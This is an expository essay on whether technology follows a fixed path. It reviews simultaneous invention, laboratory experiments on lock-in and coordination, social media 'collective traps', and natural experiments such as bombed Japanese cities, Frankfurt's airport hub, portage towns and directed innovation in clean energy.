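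The exceptions are few but important. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete all came long after they became possible. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, were also late, though less so. Anaesthesia is also on Ogburn and Thomas's list, with five men who used ether between 1842 and 1846. So an invention can be possible for a long time before several people make it within a few years. Something other than the prerequisites must have changed in the 1840s, perhaps what surgeons and patients expected of an operation. A cluster of inventors shows that an idea was in circulation, but doesn't explain why it wasn't fifty years earlier.

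### Societies that developed apart

The Americas before 1492 are the closest thing we have to a second run of history, with the same species and the same physics. The similarities that Barnett and colleagues list are real, but they selected the matches and did not count the differences, which is also the fault in the lists of double discoveries.

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, describes some of the differences. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs and wants AI that assists workers rather than replaces them. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull wheeled vehicles. He also notes that many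 societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed a state. In another of his examples, the Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

Like Hero's steam engine, the wheeled toy was a machine that people had invented but not put to work. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly suggests that almost anything people can invent will eventually appear as a prototype, and that most of it will work badly or find few users. Simultaneous invention is evidence only about whether a prototype will appear. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that names 23 inventors of light bulbs before Thomas Edison, which makes the bulb's invention look certain but is little help in predicting when homes would have electric light. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Johannes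 Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful there than in Europe.

The comparison therefore suggests that broad kinds of technology, such as farming, cities, writing and tax collection, recur, but not in a fixed order. The Aztecs ran an empire without carts, and the Spanish had ocean-going ships and guns when the Aztecs had neither, a difference that decided which conquered the other.

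Someone could reply that the Aztecs would have built carts and ships given enough time. Drago objects that a claim with no deadline can never be proved wrong. He also complains that Barnett and colleagues start with technologies in general, then retreat to those that offer a decisive advantage and have no good substitute. This, he argues, lets them say that any technology people manage to refuse was not decisive. The complaint is partly fair, and they could answer it by saying in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a refusal would have to last to count against their claim.

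Much shorter separations also make a difference. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in a study that Clancy reviews, found that scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85 percent. Judging by their titles, American papers before 1914 were about as similar to the closest German papers as to the closest American ones. The similarity to German papers then fell every year until the war ended. Isolation may not be the only cause, since the war may also have changed what scientists wanted to study.

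### How much of the order is fixed

A tree of prerequisites rules out many histories, since nobody could have made an electric light before generating electricity, but it fixes the order of inventions only along each branch. If two branches have five inventions each, and every invention after the first needs the one before it on its own branch and nothing from the other, the ten inventions could arrive in 252 different orders. Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields, and he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. This flexibility allows for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order.

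Clancy bases his case for strong path dependence on the number of possible inventions. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and a hundred components give 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible trios. People explore these combinations haphazardly and try only a small part of them. A few of the ideas they try get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract more money and talent because they lead, much as in Arthur's model. Small natural replays of history, such as wars or shortages that pushed inventors in a new direction, also suggest that the path can shift noticeably.

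He still expects that the major paradigms would reappear if history were rerun, with different timing, sequence and details, partly because there may be few useful combinations. People can also discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. If every society that studies magnets and wires closely enough learns that moving one near the other produces a current, then all of those societies can build generators. The measurements fit his view fairly well, but nobody has measured a "paradigm", and one defined broadly enough, such as "machines that use electricity", is almost bound to recur.

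Even if technology would end up in the same place each time, much would be left to decide. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technological determinist, accepts the comparison of history with water running downhill, but adds that much of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for more than a million years. Keller argues that the British Empire was going to break up, but that Canada gained its independence slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people.

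Other critics argue that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. Records of invention come from a world of competing people and states, so they cannot show what a better-coordinated world would do, or that such a world is coming. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that predictions of transformative AI rest on contested views of history, and that people who accept them feel pressure to build it first.

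### Near misses

Some critics of the Mechanize essay respond by citing Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer who saw a warning of five incoming American missiles on 26 September 1983. Protocol told him to report an attack, but he correctly judged the alarm to be false. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. The critics reason that if one man's judgement could matter so much, and history contains many such moments, then small differences must add up until two runs of history look nothing alike.

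Petrov's decision is strong evidence that the use of nuclear weapons was contingent, even though his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. It had no effect on whether the weapons were invented or how they were first designed, because they had existed for almost forty years. It could have affected later inventions only by averting a nuclear war, which would have delayed them by an unknown time, or prevented them altogether if nobody had survived. That contradicts the literal claim that the course of technology is fixed whatever people choose, but not the narrower claim that an industrial civilisation that survives will keep finding roughly the same things. Clancy states that condition when he asks what people invent once technological improvement has become the rule, and he adds that reaching such a state is "hardly a given".

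Survival also limits what historians can learn from the record. They can study only a world in which the disaster did not happen, so a long unbroken series of inventions is very little evidence of how close it came to ending.

Small differences don't always pile up, either. In Arthur's market without increasing returns, early accidents fade, and an inventor's accident also fades if three rivals are a year behind. To show that individuals can redirect invention, the critics need someone whose work nobody else was about to do. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov is a better candidate than Petrov. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also reviews, describe how from the 1930s he built a school in Moscow that trained Vladimir Arnold, who opened a new field of geometry. American mathematicians, largely cut off from Soviet work, did far less in those areas than the size of their profession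 would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But the numbers of papers and citations changed little when the two communities reconnected, so it is unclear how much mathematics as a whole had lost from the separation.

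## Experiments and surveys on groups that get stuck

Experimenters can repeat a small market sixty times, unlike the history of the typewriter, and decide beforehand which product is better and which arrives first. Players, often in groups of four, compete for a few dollars in sessions that last about an hour. Like Arthur's models, these experiments can help explain which design prevails, and they can also help explain how people come to use it.

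### A head start that did not last

Sceptics of the QWERTY story have a favourite laboratory result, from *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009). Eighty people played in groups of four, with two players acting like buyers and two like sellers. Players earned more when those of the other type chose the same platform, or marketplace, and less when the other player of their own type did. Each platform charged an entry fee. A market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five rounds, and after that everyone chose afresh in every round.

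In one version, each player earned 9 points a round after fees if all four met on the better platform, and 7 if all four met on the worse one. A player who was the only one to leave the worse platform earned 1.

The head start gave the first platform no lasting advantage. Players never got stuck on the worse platform in any of sixty markets, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that a better but more expensive newcomer had 90 percent of the market after four rounds. When the better platform came first, a worse newcomer drew some players away for two rounds, and then they went back. Marginal Revolution proposed abandoning the whole theory of lock-in, except perhaps for languages, where switching is hard.

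The payoffs help explain why the players escaped. Someone who moves first loses 6 points in that round. If the other three follow in the next round, the first mover gains 2 points in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 18 in all. If nobody follows, the player can switch back. In Arthur's model, by contrast, adopters choose once and keep what they bought. So the experiment tests whether a head start and people's expectations are enough to lock a market in, but it doesn't test what happens when switching means scrapping equipment.

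### The same game with one payoff raised

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, obtained the original software and instructions and ran the game again with 108 students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs they got the original result. Then they raised a single payoff. It goes to a player who stays on the worse platform, with both players of the other type, after the rival of their own type has left. If the player who leaves is a seller, the points after fees are:

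| Situation | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| All four are on the worse platform | 7 each | 7 each |
| One seller leaves: the seller who left | 1 | 1 |
| One seller leaves: the seller who stayed | 8 | 19 |
| One seller leaves: each of the two buyers | 2 | 2 |
| All four are on the better platform | 9 each | 9 each |

After this change, the better platform's share fell below 30 percent. In theory the change should not matter, because the remaining seller already did better by staying and nobody earns 19 once all four players are in the same place. But each departure now produced a windfall for the rival who stayed, and players tended to repeat whatever had paid well before. Heggedal and Helland compare the windfall to the high profits that a technology may offer a supplier without competitors.

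These markets did not get locked in, though. In the last set of rounds, players in the changed game switched platforms between rounds 27 percent of the time, against 4 percent in the original. Heggedal and Helland say the failures were not QWERTY outcomes, since the players failed to agree on any platform. Contrary to the 2009 result, the head start did have an effect. Giving the worse platform the early monopoly lowered a player's chance of choosing the better one by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the changed ones, although the first estimate is statistically shaky. The comparison of final rounds rests on 27 small markets.

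Other laboratory markets gave mixed results. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that when one platform was simply better, players converged on it even where theory allowed both to survive. Both platforms lasted only when they suited different users, and according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), the difference had to be large. Uneven gains can also keep a worse option in use. *Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* describes sellers who, under some cost conditions, stayed in a less efficient market because its prices favoured them, even as their customers left.

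In most of these games a player could change back. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) made the move irreversible and let each player know only their own preferences, which is closer to the situation of someone buying machinery. Players followed readily once somebody had moved, but they were more reluctant to go first than the theory predicts.

### Forty-eight songs in eight parallel worlds

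Unlike players in a platform game, most buyers have no table showing which option is better, so they look at what other people have bought. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured how this affects a market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

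Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of participants who saw no counts. Because the worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and the same kind of listener, they were eight runs of the same process.

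In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, depending on who happened to come early.

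The more participants knew about one another's choices, the more they agreed, so the winner in any one world looked obvious. But the winner also became harder to predict from one world to the next. Wide agreement that a product deserved to win is therefore poor evidence that it was bound to win.

Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and far more products. But a listener loses nothing by liking an unpopular song, whereas a railway with an unpopular gauge loses traffic. The result held up with a quite different set of participants. In a further study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking and showed it to new listeners as if it were true. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

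### Why using a product does not prove that it helps

Social media may do more harm than a music market that picks the second-best song. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks on their own, and how much if other participating students at their university were also being asked to leave. They also asked whether users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all those students leave together, themselves included.

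The researchers told the students that a computer would draw the sum on offer, and that only those who had said they would accept that sum would get it. The students therefore had nothing to gain by asking for more than they would really accept.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if others were also asked | $39 | $37 |
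| Average sum users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average sum non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |

Economists usually infer that people benefit from what they choose to use. But a person deciding whether to use an app compares having it with going without it while everybody else keeps it. Judging whether the app does people good requires comparing the current world with one in which nobody has it, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

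For the average user, using TikTok was worth $55 more than being the only one on campus without it, but $24 less than having no TikTok on campus at all. Being the only one left out was therefore $79 worse than a campus without TikTok, so the average user accepts a loss of $24 to avoid one of $79. People in that position can be expected to use the app heavily whether or not they are glad it exists.

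Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, which give non-users little reason to feel excluded, and people put a large positive value on everyone having them. In their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they report that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who would rather have the platform switched off for everyone. A company can also gain by making that fear worse, since a product sells better when going without it hurts more. They mention, as an example, the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone.

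The dollar figures need some caution. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Also, no campus ever switched off. The researchers had promised to arrange that at universities where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but their panel covered about 7 percent of undergraduates on average. Participants still put the chance of a switch-off at about 45 percent, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception.

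The case for a trap is also weaker for Instagram. Fewer than half of its users would have paid to remove it, and the median user wanted about $10 in compensation. Among TikTok users, 60 percent would pay for a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the app. Some of those willing to pay may have just wanted a break.

An earlier draft, from Bursztyn and colleagues in 2023, has rare evidence on the pace of new products. Of the iPhone owners surveyed, 91 percent would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. They had nothing at stake in answering, and they may not have considered that each model would then have to stay on the market longer. Still, the result suggests that buyers can sustain a pace of releases that few of them want.

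When others on campus were also asked to leave TikTok, about 70 percent of users still wanted payment before they would give it up. If everyone else left, a student would be tempted to go back, perhaps to be the one person who still knew the latest trends. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that coordination alone would solve the problem.

### A few people who take too much

The remedy would have to be a rule that keeps binding people after they agree to it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested such a rule on a version of the commons problem in which overuse harms later groups. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance that another would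 follow. Nobody gained personally by holding back, and the people who benefited could never return the favour.

Even so, 68 percent of people held back, taking 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that a second group was due to inherit were still full, and no pool reached the fourth group. In a group of five, one person who takes 20 while the others take 10 brings the total to 60, which is enough to ruin the pool. If 68 percent of people are restrained, a random group of five has only about a 15 percent chance of having no greedy member.

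In another treatment each player proposed an amount, and everyone then received the middle proposal. All twenty pools survived in every generation. Much of this is arithmetic, because three restrained players out of five are now enough, and if the same 68 percent of people are restrained, a random group has an 81 percent chance of including at least three. People also showed more restraint under voting, with 88 percent proposing 10 units or fewer, which raises the chance to nearly 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues think that many people are willing to hold back as long as they don't feel like fools, and a vote that binds everyone removes that worry.

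A vote that bound only three of the five players did much worse. In simulations of thousands of pools, based on the players' actual decisions, 84 percent of pools survived 15 generations under the full vote and 1.5 percent under the partial one. The partial vote's result works out to about a three in four chance of surviving each generation, so a rule can seem to work fairly well for a while even though the pool almost always collapses in the end. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries.

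Full voting still mostly worked when the pool could withstand losing only 30 or 40 units, and later experimenters found that it helped even when players did not know the exact limit. But in the laboratory, the software enforced the vote by handing out only the agreed amount. Unlike countries, players could not cheat, hire lobbyists or leave the group. The researchers also found that more democratic countries score higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, even after allowing for income and several other differences. That fits their argument, though a correlation among 128 countries could have many other causes.

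### How large a committed minority has to be

Change often has to start without a vote, when some people act differently before the rest. Theorists and observers had put the necessary minority between 10 and 40 percent. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that varied the size of the minority to find the tipping point. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and saw a picture of a face. They earned money if both typed the same name for it and lost money if the names differed. Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added a few confederates who always used the same alternative name.

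Confederates failed when they made up less than 25 percent of a group, and on average only 6 percent of the other members in those groups were using the new name by the end. The largest share of confederates that failed was 21 percent. When they made up 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

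The tipping point is so sharp because of how people learn from recent encounters. Centola and colleagues estimated that their players remembered about twelve encounters and used the name that would have earned them the most in those. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and nobody else has switched yet, a player has about a 1 in 70 chance of having met it in at least seven of the last twelve encounters. If 15 percent is committed, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each player who switches then spreads the new name, so once the committed group is large enough, players switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

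The 25 percent is easy to overinterpret because it includes only people who never waver, which is much more demanding than a quarter who would like a change. Centola and colleagues say the figure is not universal. The convention in the experiment was also only minutes old, the rival name was just as good, and nobody had bought anything. Electric cars, for example, need not take over once they make up a quarter of sales, because a driver who sticks with petrol does not lose money each time they meet someone with an electric car.

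A committed minority also does not have to be right. Centola and colleagues expect that governments and companies could use the same method, and they cite work on people the Chinese government pays to shift the tone of online discussion.

### What people believe about everyone else

In the voting experiment, many people's restraint seems to have depended on what they expected of others, and such expectations can be badly wrong. The Global Climate Change Survey, whose results Peter Andre and three fellow economists published in 2024, covered close to 130,000 people in 125 countries. *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024) reports that interviewers reached them by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. IZA's *Broad majority of global population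 supports climate action* adds that 89 percent wanted more political action.

The survey then asked people what share of their compatriots would say yes to the same question. The average guess was 43 percent, and Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country. Someone who will contribute only if at least half the country does would stay out if they believed the figure was 43 percent, although it is actually well over half. If many people reason this way, their failure to contribute confirms what the others believe. Telling them the real number would cost very little compared with paying them to contribute or passing a law.

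But the 69 percent is only the share who said yes to an interviewer, and actual payments might come closer to the pessimistic guess. If they did, a person who expects neighbours to talk generously and pay little would be right. The game in which 68 percent of players left something for later groups suggests that much of the goodwill is real, although those players gave up a few units in a game, not part of their income every year. The survey is firm evidence that people misjudge what others say they would do, and weaker evidence that correcting the mistake would produce money.

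### When groups get out

Whether a group can leave a bad state depends a great deal on whether anyone would gain by going back after everyone has left. In the platform game, a player who returned alone to the worse platform would earn 1 instead of 9, so the new arrangement held without help. The names for faces worked the same way. Groups like these need a push at the start, which might come from a few stubborn people, an agreed date or a company that pays the first customers. In the shared pool, and perhaps on a campus without TikTok, each person can still gain by breaking the agreement, so the rule has to stay in force. Adopting a common railway gauge is a problem of the first kind and limiting antibiotic resistance is one of the second, and a campaign that suits one may fail for the other.

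What people earn partway through a change also affects whether it happens. Heggedal and Helland changed only what a player earned by staying while a rival left, keeping the starting point and destination the same, and that was enough to stop the move. Anyone planning a transition should therefore ask who profits partway through it. A government could tax that profit or compensate the people who go first.

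Laboratory games make escape from lock-in look easier than it is. Players in the platform games could see which option was better, whereas the utilities that ordered reactors in the 1960s could not. The players also had no equipment or skills to lose. In a group of four, each player makes up a quarter of the market, so one player can send a signal that all the others notice, which no single driver or farmer can do. No player earned a living from the worse platform and used that income to defend it.

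In other respects the games make escape look harder. Heggedal and Helland enforced strict silence, as experimenters often do, so that players could not strike a bargain, and the Norwegian students had about 75 minutes. Outside the laboratory, people who share a problem can talk it over for years, as the fishers of Alanya did before they agreed on their rota.

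## Natural experiments on whether temporary shocks change a path for good

People in natural experiments have more at stake than players in laboratory games, because they can lose homes, factories and careers. These experiments work best when an event, such as a war or a new border, affects some places but not others for reasons largely unrelated to their prospects.

If the places hit by a temporary shock return to their old course once it passes, the system probably has one stable state, which lasting conditions such as harbours or climate determine. If they stay different, the system has more than one stable state, and the shock moved it from one to another.

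Neither inference is certain. In Arthur's example, newcomers of both types choose technology A once its lead exceeds 20. If A leads by 100 and a disaster wipes out 70 of its users, the lead drops to 30, newcomers keep choosing A, and the market recovers as though it had only one resting place. If the disaster wipes out 85, the lead drops to 15, the two types choose differently again, and B wins one time in seven. A recovery may therefore mean only that the shock was too small. A lasting difference is good evidence only if the shock really ended and nothing else changed in the meantime.

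### Bombed cities in Japan

During the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, most heavily in the last five months. They destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities and killed about 300,000 people. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) followed 303 cities, about 80 percent of which had almost no damage. Chance played a large part in which cities were spared. Sapporo was out of range, and cloud hid Kokura, the first-choice target for the second atomic bomb, so the crew bombed Nagasaki instead.

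Davis and Weinstein compared each city's population growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards, counting only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. An estimate of 0 means that bombed cities never made up their losses, and −1 means that they made them up completely. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05. After they adjusted for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. The typical city had regained its relative size within about twenty years.

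Government money explains little of this. Reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of the growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960. Most of the people who left bombed cities were refugees, who may have gone home. But Hiroshima also returned to its prewar trend, only a little later than the others, even though the bomb killed about a fifth of its residents.

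Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography largely determines which places are crowded, while increasing returns help determine how crowded they get. Consistent with this, they found that Japan's regions ranked in much the same order of population density in 1600 as in 1998, even though the country closed itself to most trade, reopened and industrialised in between.

But increasing returns can also restore an old pattern. The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima and spared the outskirts, yet *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the layout of activity within the city returned to its prewar state within five years. In the paper's model, the centre recovers because people and jobs are drawn to places that already have many of them. If everyone expects everyone else to return to the old centre, people benefit from returning there, even if another site would have done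 as well.

Studies of other bombed countries disagree about whether the destruction had lasting effects. *Broadstreet's Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities diverged.

### The airport that did not move back

Before the Second World War, Berlin was the centre of German air travel, handling 30.8 percent of the country's air passengers in 1937 compared with Frankfurt's 9.5 percent. After the division of Germany, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, and by 1988 the positions had reversed, with Frankfurt handling 36.5 percent of West German traffic and Berlin 8.4 percent. Reunification in 1990 removed the cause of this reversal, but Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, found no sign that the hub was returning to Berlin. Over the following decade, Berlin's share of passengers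 fell slightly and Frankfurt's rose slightly.

Before the war, Frankfurt's share of air traffic was similar to those of Cologne, Hamburg and Munich. The most likely reason for its later rise is that the US military chose it in 1948 as its European air terminal. It then became the main base for the airlift that supplied blockaded West Berlin, and it gained a second runway.

Redding and colleagues compared Germany with 15 other western European countries. In all 15, the busiest airport of 1937 was still the busiest in 2002 and was in the largest city. Neither was true of Germany, where Berlin had fallen to fourth place.

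The hub might have stayed in Frankfurt because the city had become the better site for other reasons. Redding and colleagues tested this and found that Frankfurt is not much closer than Berlin to the places Germans fly to. The average distance to the destinations in their data was 3,818 kilometres from Frankfurt and 3,838 from Berlin. Frankfurt stands out for its connecting passengers, handling about 82 percent of the travellers who passed through Germany on their way between two other countries. Airlines gain from having connecting flights at one airport, and nobody can recover the money already spent on building a hub. The estimated difference in profit between the candidate cities was small compared with the cost of building another hub.

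This is good evidence that more than one stable outcome is possible, but in an industry where that is unusually likely. The shock, Germany's division, also lasted more than forty years. In surveys in the 1980s, fewer than one in ten West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had good reason to treat the border as permanent. Berlin opened a large new airport in 2020, but Frankfurt is still far busier.

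### Towns at rapids that no longer matter

The bombing of Japan destroyed buildings but not the harbours and plains that had made the sites attractive. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied the opposite case, in which a site lost its advantage but kept its people. Early American traders moved goods by river and had to carry them overland around rapids, which is called portage, so merchants and warehouses gathered at the rapids. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River, where boats bringing tobacco from inland met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways made such stops unnecessary during the nineteenth century.

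Many portage sites in the southeastern United States lie on the "fall line", where rivers drop from higher ground to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin compared places within 15 miles of a point where a river crosses this line with other places in the same river basins. In the year 2000, census tracts near the old portages were about three times as densely populated as otherwise similar tracts, and counties about two and a half times. Night-time lights were about 65 percent brighter. (They describe the gaps as 50 to 110 percent, but their estimates are in logarithms, which understate large differences when read as percentages.)

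The details support the trade explanation. Goods once came downriver to Augusta, Georgia, from a large basin. Louisville, Georgia, had a much smaller basin and is now about a tenth of Augusta's size. The Mississippi crosses the fall line without rapids, and no city stands at that crossing. As a check, Bleakley and Lin looked at sites farther inland on the same rivers and found no clear advantage there.

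Old buildings do not seem to keep people in the portage towns. Little of today's housing dates from the portage era, and portage towns have a smaller share of such housing than other places in the sample. Bleakley and Lin think that people and firms want to be near one another and could gather at any of many similar sites, so the old trading posts determined which sites they chose. They suggest that Japan's cities returned so closely to their prewar pattern because the terrain there varies much more than in the flat American Midwest and coastal South. Chance has more influence where the alternatives are nearly equal, as in Arthur's model.

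### French cotton under blockade

The airport and portage town examples concern where people do things. Réka Juhász studied whether a temporary shock could also change which technology people use. British spinners had machines that made cotton yarn so cheaply that few continental producers could compete. During the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815), fighting and blockade disrupted trade between Britain and the French Empire and pushed British goods onto roundabout smuggling routes. This sheltered spinners in the north of the empire from British competition far more than those in the south.

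Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared regions that gained more protection with regions that gained less. The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity during the wars. Long after trade resumed, they still did more mechanised spinning, and in an earlier version of the paper Juhász also found that their spinning firms had higher labour productivity. Industry in those regions produced more value per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

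How permanent the effect was therefore depends on what one measures, because the protected regions kept a lead in cotton for decades but eventually lost their wider industrial advantage. Juhász also noted that in 1850 France and Belgium, both inside the empire during the wars, had larger cotton spinning industries than continental countries without such protection. She took this as a sign that adopting the new technology was ["far from inevitable"]. This comparison is weaker than the one between regions because it covers only a few countries, which differed in many other ways.

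The blockade changed when and where people adopted a machine that already worked in Britain. Juhász warns against using the result to justify tariffs today. She told the American Economic Association that the argument for protecting young industries works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that companies can now move know-how between countries much more easily.

### How profit steers invention

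A temporary push might also change what people invent. Economists study this as "directed technical change". They assume that inventors work on what they expect to be profitable. A better solar panel earns more if customers spend a lot on solar power, so larger markets attract more investment. Inventors also build on earlier work, so a field that has received more attention has better technology to start from.

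Whether this makes an early lead grow or shrink depends on how easily one product can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. If clean energy becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to fossil energy, its use relative to fossil energy rises by about ε percent. In a simple version of the theory:

reward for clean invention ÷ reward for fossil invention = constant × (clean productivity ÷ fossil productivity)^(ε − 1)

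If the cost of clean energy halves relative to fossil energy, the effects are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Clean use relative to fossil use | Clean spending relative to fossil spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises to 1.4 times its old level | falls to 0.7 times |
| 1 | rises to 2 times | stays the same |
| 1.86 | rises to 3.6 times | rises to 1.8 times |
| 3 | rises to 8 times | rises to 4 times |

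When ε is below 1, people need both kinds of energy, so spending moves towards the one that has fallen behind. Inventors follow the spending, and the gap closes. When ε is above 1, the leader attracts more spending and more inventors, which widens its lead. Nearly all invention then eventually goes to clean energy if clean technology starts out above a certain threshold of quality, and to fossil fuels if it starts out below it.

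A temporary policy can therefore have a permanent effect. A government can subsidise clean research until the technology passes the threshold and then stop, because inventors will then keep working on it for profit. An elasticity above 1 is enough for a lead to reinforce itself, but the 2012 model that later work builds on has a stricter condition for a temporary policy to stop emissions. Clean and fossil energy must be such close substitutes that growth based on clean energy no longer raises demand for fossil fuels. Otherwise the policy has to continue indefinitely.

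*Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 1.86 for the elasticity of substitution between green and fossil electricity in its model. That is well above 1, but a single number may be misleading. Solar power can easily replace gas on a sunny afternoon but not on a winter night, so the last fifth of fossil electricity is likely to be harder to replace than the first. Cheaper storage would make that last fifth easier to replace.

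### Car patents and the shale gas boom

Evidence from the car industry suggests that prices influence what inventors work on. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tracked individual firms' patents across 80 countries, separating "clean" patents, such as those for electric and hydrogen cars, from "dirty" ones for internal combustion engines. Firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep inventing the same kind of technology as before, and other inventors' work in the same field strengthened this tendency.

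A habit of this kind may not be permanent. Suppose a year of high fuel prices leads to 100 extra clean patents, and every two extra patents lead to one more the following year. The firms end up with 200 extra patents in total, but after five years the shock adds only about 3 a year. A temporary tax can change the direction of invention permanently only if each extra patent leads, on average, to at least one more. Path dependence in the patent record makes a permanent change possible but does not prove it.

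The American shale gas boom was a larger test. New drilling methods increased US shale gas production more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Gas replaced much of the coal in power stations, and it emits less carbon than coal. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the boom cut emissions from electricity by about 4.5 percent in the short run. Cheap gas also made it less profitable to improve clean energy. Renewable energy patents fell from 1.9 percent of all US patents in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016, and the ratio of renewable to fossil-fuel patents also dropped in Canada, France and Germany.

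To see whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 32 countries between 1978 and 2016. When the price was 1 percent higher, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents among domestic inventors was about 0.25 percent higher. At that rate, halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by only about 16 percent, whereas the number of green patent filings by American inventors fell by 71 percent between 2009 and 2016. Part of the gap exists because the estimate excludes whatever affected all countries at once, including how inventors worldwide responded to American gas. Other causes probably contributed. Acemoglu and colleagues say their figures are correlations and inventors may have used up the easier ideas. They doubt that competition from Chinese solar panels was the main cause, since wind patents fell too.

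A more recent study, *Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?* (2025), used patents from many countries between 1978 and 2018. It estimates that the boom lowered the number of green patents per fossil-fuel patent by 1.60, and the number of renewable patents by 0.93. This strengthens the case that gas played a part. But no country can serve as an unaffected comparison, because inventors sell their products worldwide. If cheap American gas discouraged German inventors as well, comparing the two countries would understate its effect.

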